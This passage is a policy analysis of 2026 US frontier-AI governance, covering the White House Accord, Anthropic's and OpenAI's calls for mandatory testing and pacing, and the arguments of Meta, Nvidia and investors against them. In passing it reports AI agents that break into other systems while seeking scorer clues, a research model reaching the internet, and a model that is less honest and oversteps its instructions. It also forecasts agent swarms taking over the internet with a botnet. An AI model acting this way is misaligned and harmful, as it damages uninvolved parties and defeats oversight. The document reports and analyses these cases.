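The administration had first planned for the government itself to test models. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told his cybersecurity team to develop tests of whether American frontier models could hack critical software and systems. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's initial alarm to how well Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in software. The administration later put export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

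By early August officials had a draft framework. They invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers to review it at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House. Under the draft, companies planning to release new models would voluntarily submit them for government testing first. Trump reportedly wanted the models 30 days before release. The framework might also determine which businesses could use a model before it was reviewed. The White House did not say how the tests would work or what would happen if a model did badly.

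The White House did not publish the framework after the meeting either. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of policy groups, asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to frontier systems. Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer who knows the exact test can train a model to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested keeping the tests classified while publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Export controls on hardware already set public limits on measures such as processor speed.

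The August draft would have had the government test a model shortly before release. The Accord relies instead on the company's own controls and a private auditor, and no federal examiner tests the model. It covers more of a model's life than the draft did, including training.

Politics probably explains much of the change. Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax". But congressional elections were due in November, and by late September, according to Eastland, more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails on AI. Administration officials had also distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Endorsing outside auditors was therefore a concession. Eastland described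 the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and Trump promised on the day he signed it never to "stifle" the technology's growth.

### Who oversees it

After the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor.

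When Trump announced the task force, he linked it to the Accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the released material that gave it a role in enforcement. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, said the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He cited finance as a precedent because regulators there had worked out risk models with the industry.

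Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the Accord and still advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

### The December meeting

The Accord set no dates. The deadlines followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement issued afterwards.

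| Deadline | What each company is to do | How the White House worded it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed to" this |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed to" this |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed to" this |
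| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim to" do this |

Companies need only produce a plan for controls by the end of December. The accord's wording is loosest on the board committee, so a company whose committee had not met by 31 January could still say that it had tried.

The order of the deadlines is awkward because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Its board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. Unless a company moves faster than required, the committee will be able to confirm that a team, an auditor and a set of standards exist, but will have little evidence that the controls work. CNA's account of the statement includes no date for a finished audit.

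The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, although the six could agree on a common set. Some companies will have more to do than others to meet the deadlines. OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators in November, in a pilot that it says supports its Accord commitments.

Officials and companies at the meeting also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secret.

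### The argument over self-policing

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies signed because they wanted Americans and their customers to have confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He called the Accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. Sundar Pichai of Google called the moment "historic and consequential".

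Agreement among rivals has some value, given Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. If every leading American developer pays for an auditor and an internal team, none of them loses much by doing so. The companies also reached the Accord within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, probably faster than Congress would have passed a law, and they can revise their standards as models change. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, which he said includes better ways of making models safe. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week also welcomed the White House's hands-off approach.

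Dario Amodei of Anthropic sounded less satisfied, even on the day he signed. He said the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

Critics object that the companies have set their own test. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" because the hacking incidents would have graver consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. David Robinson, the safety leader who had resigned from OpenAI, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law".

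Robinson added that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Defenders of the Accord could also cite this pace, because a detailed statute might be out of date before it took effect. But it makes the Accord's own timetable look slow. The last deadline falls four months after the signing, while OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor.

The administration answers that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", as Trump put it, and that tighter rules could give Chinese firms an advantage. Clayton argued that the United States would be better able to deal with the risks if it got there first. Trump has also said that federal law enforcement can handle people who misuse AI, but the summer's incidents involved no malicious user to prosecute. Competition with China is a reason not to slow down, but it does not explain why the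 companies should write the standards for their own audits, since a government could set them without asking anyone to pause.

The Accord's sentence about future laws comes closer to answering the objection, because it treats self-policing as a possible first stage. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report would be due around 1 February 2027, a day after the Accord's last deadline. But Trump has already ruled out federal regulation of AI.

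## The case for outside evaluators and mandatory testing, as Anthropic and OpenAI make it

Dario Amodei called for a binding law on frontier AI more than three months before he signed the Accord for Anthropic. He made the case in three essays, published in June, September and November 2026, each asking for more than the last. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the second essay. Both companies argue that a developer's own promises are not enough, because outsiders cannot check them and a rival can gain an advantage by promising less.

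### Testing modelled on aircraft certification

Anthropic had until then mainly backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei defended that earlier caution in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. But he thought Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws had since proved that AI models mattered to national security.

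Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and he wanted something similar for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party would test the model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

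The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit the power to block models to the four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly and guard their models' weights, the internal values a thief would need to copy a model.

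Amodei published this in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The power to block models that he proposed covered only deployment, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model. Aviation regulators also restrict where an uncertified aircraft may make test flights, but the measures Amodei listed included no similar limit on how developers test a model.

### Why the Hugging Face attack changed his argument

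By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

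The other reason was the attack itself. It did little economic damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could have caused a catastrophe. He wrote that such a swarm might, within six to 12 months, be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every developer to act as though its own agents had carried out the attack, since Anthropic and others had experienced similar but milder incidents.

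The botnet forecast is Amodei's personal judgement, and its earliest date is March 2027. He also described the agents' targets as unrelated to their task, which overlooks METR and Redwood's finding that the agents were looking for clues about the scorer. The finding makes the behaviour easier to explain but not much more reassuring, because any agent trained to score well might find a similar reason to act this way.

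In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now observe these faults directly. He believed that if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

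He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess training methods as well as finished models.
- **Coordination among companies in democracies.** They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
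- **Coordination between states.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them of its competitors. The other two steps depend partly on this one, because a company that holds back will want to know that its rivals are doing the same, and an evaluator inside each company could confirm it. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the November essay, though its critics dispute how close the evaluators' access comes to an employee's.

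Coordination between states had less support. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". But later that month the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

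### What Anthropic wants in law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes both in detail.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
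| Risk assessment | An assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes its own risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, with official power to block training, internal use or release | Invites outside testers, who cannot block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with employee-like access | Has begun working with them |
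| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Official power to block a model that reaches a set capability level without matching safety and security | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

The main change since June is that the law would cover training and internal use, and therefore models a developer does not plan to release. To also cover evaluations, a bill would need to make clear that testing a model counts as using it.

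The waiting period is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each new model before it helped make another, and the responsible agency could extend it. Amodei likened the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI thought 60 to 90 days was too short and said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. If training took no time, even a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year.

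For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could stop them from training or deploying a model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities. He preferred the second method, with an agency setting the thresholds. This resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, except that the developer would no longer decide whether its model had passed.

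He also wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies that obeyed it to remain liable for harm they caused through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points but doubted that the required risk assessments would have much force. A company could write one that satisfied the law without being candid, and he asked who would judge whether it was good enough.

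Anthropic's most visible voluntary step was to postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if dissatisfied in January. Smaller research projects continued. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

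During the 14-day wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Where OpenAI differs

Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's second essay. Altman then said he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He matched Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

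A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a fuller position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

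In principle, OpenAI's approach is stricter than Amodei's. His fifth principle would let a model become as capable as its safeguards allowed, while OpenAI's approach would let society decide how far AI should surpass people, even if alignment succeeded completely.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next fragment of text a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested the idea a week earlier, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

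Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model behaves. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to overstep its instructions. Those faults might not affect a model's score for predicting text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

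The two companies differ most over enforcement. Amodei names an agency, licensed testers and a power to block. OpenAI's November statement does not mention legislation or the US government, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had called for mandatory rules in September, so these omissions may not mean much, but they leave Anthropic's proposal much closer to something Congress could enact.

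They also view competition differently. Altman wrote in September that AI could go badly wrong if people lost control of it or if power became concentrated in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI therefore wants many companies to succeed. Amodei relies more on a careful leading company, whose competitors will copy its good practices when they see them attract staff and customers.

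### Support from other companies

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay, but Alberto credits only Altman with a matching promise to admit evaluators. Agreeing that the industry should slow down commits a company to little until someone specifies by how much. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November plan more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had proposed. Google and xAI, but not Microsoft, accepted an external auditor or evaluator through the Accord, without settling how much it may see.

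American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact between AI companies to delay new models might look like such an agreement, however good the reason. Common safety standards are easier to defend, which may be why Amodei wanted companies to start on them voluntarily while Congress worked on legislation. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's help.

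Because the Accord is voluntary, it cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law. A statutory waiting period would avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying a law and would not need a pact with its rivals. It would also spare careful companies the disadvantage of acting alone. This is probably the best argument for legislation over another voluntary agreement.

### The charge of commercial motive

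Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to entrench its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in 2025. The charge gained force on 19 November, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Amodei published his third essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

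The rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of a motive. Even Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scathing about the essay, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

Tech Trenches' stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so no outsider can confirm the delay. Anthropic had also already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to the business. The essay presented the same decision as an example for the industry and added alignment as a reason. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay was very likely real, as Tech Trenches concedes. An embedded evaluator could check the dates against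 the company's plans.

An electoral motive is less plausible, because Amodei called for mandatory testing in June and again four weeks after the midterm elections. The September essay did appear less than two months before the vote, when opinion polls showed support for stricter rules.

Amodei replies that caution has cost Anthropic money. He wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also says Anthropic has favoured regulation even when it was accused of hype and regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The economist Alex Tabarrok is also sceptical of the capture theory, according to UA.News. He argues that industries usually win favourable rules slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is taking place in public and most people are wary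 of the companies.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essays. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI praised the November essay but said Anthropic had used its influence to support just one federal bill. That draft, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. After the leak, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. In November Amodei said that passing as much of his five principles as possible would be one of his top priorities. To test that commitment, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

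### Why the companies do not slow down alone

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that if Anthropic stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that they couldn't. He also thinks Anthropic can influence other companies most as a leading developer. He says that when recruits turn down other firms and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those firms take more interest in the practice.

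By his estimate, a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is therefore a substantial concession. OpenAI likewise says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Both companies keep going because they fear falling behind, but they may still not be slowing down enough. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, and six weeks is just over a tenth of a year. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic imposes 14 days on itself but wants Congress to impose 60 to 90 on everyone, which suggests roughly how much more cautious it thinks it could be if its competitors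 had to follow the same rule.

Amodei also weakens his own case for staying in front by conceding in a footnote that a company can still raise the industry's standards, though less powerfully, when it is not the leader. Mowshowitz adds that a company racing to set a good example also encourages the others to race. Shareholders may now add to the pressure. The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press comment, cites Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who recalled that after its own share offering Facebook kept invoking its mission while finding harmful new ways to hold users' attention.

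*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, what Anthropic and OpenAI do in Congress matters more than a six-week delay. So8res does not claim to know whether building the technology for that reason is moral.

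## The case against mandatory review, as Meta, Nvidia and investors make it

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both signed the Accord, but two weeks earlier both had argued publicly against compulsory measures. On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei's second essay, Zuckerberg suggested that AI companies did not need an industry-wide slowdown, and Huang told a conference in San Francisco that they did not need new laws. Several well-known investors took the same side. Most of them accept that AI carries risks but doubt that developers need a regulator to make them careful. They also expect compulsory review to protect the largest companies and help China.

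### Zuckerberg on customers and lawsuits

Zuckerberg argues that customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so a developer that doesn't fix the fault will lose business to one that does. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. He added that a company whose models cause harm will face lawsuits. Meta itself had faced several liability suits unrelated to AI in recent months, and in August it agreed to pay billions of dollars.

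Zuckerberg's example was Muse, a system of personal AI agents that Meta launched in September after delaying it for several months to work on safety and security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The weekend before, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling", meaning that it could limit how fast Meta makes its models more powerful.

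ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta already has independent experts and critics review its work, and that Zuckerberg wants other developers to do the same. But he treats this as the industry's own responsibility, so each company would still choose its reviewers and decide what to do about their findings.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports him. No regulator ordered it, and Sam Altman's explanation was that users would not have liked the model.

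However, customers punish only the faults they notice and dislike. Zuckerberg wrote that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them", but a user might be content with an agent that broke into somebody else's server to finish a job, and a criminal would want one. The Muse delay also concerned a product that was about to reach customers, whereas Meta's own breach happened while it was testing Muse Spark 1.1, and the model changed the systems of an uninvolved company.

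### Huang on engineering

Huang spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where earlier that day Amodei had argued for slowing down. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, Huang argued that AI is complicated software built by people, not an alien mind, so people can control it, and that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one. He thinks a company that doubts its product should stop and fix it, and should otherwise move as fast as it can.

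Huang went further in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times later that month. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI labs are "companies with agency", which can always decline to launch something unsafe. If they had no way of containing their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He pointed to civil and criminal liability, and wanted the authorities to apply the many existing laws.

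Closing a company, as Huang's rule would, is a heavier penalty than blocking one of its models. But Huang does not explain who would determine that a developer had lost control of its experiments. After a research model reached the internet in September, OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough to resume training. To apply Huang's rule before anybody gets hurt, an outsider would need the power to inspect test environments and shut them down, which is much of what supporters of mandatory review want.

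Calling safety an engineering problem also doesn't settle whether the law should play a role. Building a safe aircraft is an engineering problem too, and the law requires manufacturers to show a regulator that their aircraft are safe.

Nvidia's chips train and run the largest models, so slower AI development would probably reduce its sales. Huang thinks AI companies stress security dangers because they plan to sell security products. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* quotes him as asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Both sides have a commercial interest, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

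### Victims who were not customers

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) object in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's harm came before there was a product to judge. The failures were in how companies developed and tested their models, before any outside party had access to them. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

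Customers may still react to an incident. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, argues that after the Hugging Face incident it is "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. Customer pressure works only if customers hear about incidents, and Google said nothing about its three breaches until a newspaper asked.

Lawsuits can protect more people than customer choice can, since a bystander can sue a careless company without having bought anything from it. But the bystander must know it was harmed and by whom. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, and the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The loss must also be large enough to justify the cost of suing, and the damage in these cases was mostly modest. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, and it probably has little interest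 in suing OpenAI, which depends on Nvidia's chips.

Strict product liability, which does not require a claimant to prove that the maker was careless, would help less than it appears to. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that European Union rules will treat standalone software as a product under this kind of liability from 9 December. But those rules compensate individuals rather than companies, and they apply to products that a maker has put on the market or into service. A company attacked by an unreleased research model would need a different kind of claim.

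Zuckerberg's and Huang's argument is therefore good for products but much weaker for tests. A legal duty to tell victims and the government about incidents would strengthen the argument, because more of the people harmed could then sue. That duty would require a new law, but a far lighter one than a licensing system.

### Sacks on asking for permission

Sacks was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. When Amodei proposed to "pace the frontier" and Altman agreed, Sacks replied "go ahead" in a post on 13 September. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace, so they can slow down without anybody's help if their unreleased models frighten them. If they demand their preferred system of regulation as a condition of slowing down, he wrote, it "will look like blackmail of the public and the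 political system". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces most of the post.

He also told the companies to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Under such a process, a developer whose model had passed an official test could tell a court that the government had found it safe, so a weak test might leave victims worse off than no test. Amodei's November proposal addresses this problem by keeping companies liable for carelessness even if they follow the rules, but Congress would have to write that into the law.

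In an interview with CBS News the next day, Sacks said Amodei should either explain how he would make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead Anthropic. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The law did not stop Anthropic from acting alone, and in November it postponed training its next model. But a voluntary delay does not bind other companies. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, agreed with Sacks that developers were free to slow down, but added that their competitors would not, "including our nation's adversaries". He was arguing for leaving the companies alone, but they give the same reason for wanting a rule that applies to everyone.

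Sacks also complains that review would cause delay. In August he attacked proposals for a body that would test and approve models before release, modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Anthropic, quotes him in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) as saying that approval of new aircraft and drugs takes years and that "China's gonna win if we do this".

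The length of the queue would depend on how many models needed testing and how many examiners were available. Few companies train frontier models, and the White House's August draft reportedly asked for 30 days rather than years, but that is about as long as the gap OpenAI had planned between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Much of the staff at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had also been under an order to stop work, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June essay by a former member of Trump's White House staff who notes that he does not speak for OpenAI. A mandatory test that relied on such an office could easily produce the queue Sacks fears.

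The same essay answers the claim that no new law is needed. Without one, the administration had restricted Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 case by case, and nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had made a similar complaint in the spring, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its relations with the government. Companies that avoid a written rule may therefore still need official approval, without knowing the terms in advance.

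### Andreessen Horowitz and the cost to startups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues on behalf of the startups it invests in, which it calls Little Tech. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to such companies. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) sets out the firm's position that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

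There is a good case for regulating how models are used rather than how they are developed. The same model can help one person find a software flaw to repair it and another find one to exploit it, and existing law already punishes the second person. A rule on development imposes costs on every developer, including the many whose models will never hurt anybody. Courts can also recognise harmful use more easily than a dangerous training method, because experts disagree about which methods are dangerous.

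The firm took this position before the summer's incidents, which fit it badly because no malicious user was behind the agents at Hugging Face. A law on harmful use could still cover such cases if it counted a developer's own tests as a use, but it would then in effect be regulating development.

The other main argument is that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a newsletter article from May opposing a proposal for compulsory safety audits, argues that the cost of an audit is largely fixed, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily absorb it, while a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin could not. Many of the companies that Andreessen Horowitz backs are even smaller. The firm's *Inside Little Tech* describes teams of two or three people, often not yet incorporated, with little money and no contact with policymakers.

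A team of seven engineers is unlikely to train a frontier model, however, and existing state laws try to exempt such small companies. Amodei has pointed to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which tie their duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Startups dispute that these cut-offs spare them the extra burden, according to Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, does not give their reasons, but he thinks lawmakers should judge a law by its actual effect on companies rather than by its wording.

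Andreessen Horowitz's other complaints suggest some of the reasons. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for startups to compete with platforms that can afford to navigate it. Even an exempt company must pay someone to check that it is exempt in each state, and to check again whenever a law changes. A fast-growing startup also has to plan for losing its exemption. If a review delayed a large developer's model, startups that build their products on it would have to wait too, and might pay more for it afterwards.

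These costs are real but smaller than the cost of an audit, and one national law with a clear cut-off would remove several of them. In *Who Regulates AI*, Andreessen Horowitz itself calls for consistent rules for AI development across all 50 states. But a cut-off based on revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it sold anything. Amodei's June proposal based the cut-off on computing power instead, which would cover that laboratory and still exempt the team in Miami.

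Critics question how far the firm speaks for small companies. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, points out that Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

### The fear of capture

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and in September 2026 others extended the accusation to more companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should write the safety standards for the whole world. He called their request for looser competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

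The Dossier also argues that reviewers would tend to turn their own employers' habits into the official standard, even if every company involved were sincere. AI safety is a small field, and most people able to examine a frontier model work for the companies under examination or for institutions that those companies fund. A company with different but equally safe methods would have to adopt that standard or leave the market.

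Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of the leading AI companies, said the regulator must be somebody the companies do not know, and that the companies "can't write the rules". Amodei had named METR and Redwood Research as possible evaluators, and Huang and Isaac report that critics question both organisations' ties to Anthropic.

But this is an argument for making review more independent. A government agency with its own experts, or evaluators the developer neither chose nor paid, would address Gurley's concern better than the Accord, which lets each company pick its own auditor. People who oppose compulsory review because they fear capture should find that arrangement at least as worrying.

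### Open-weight models

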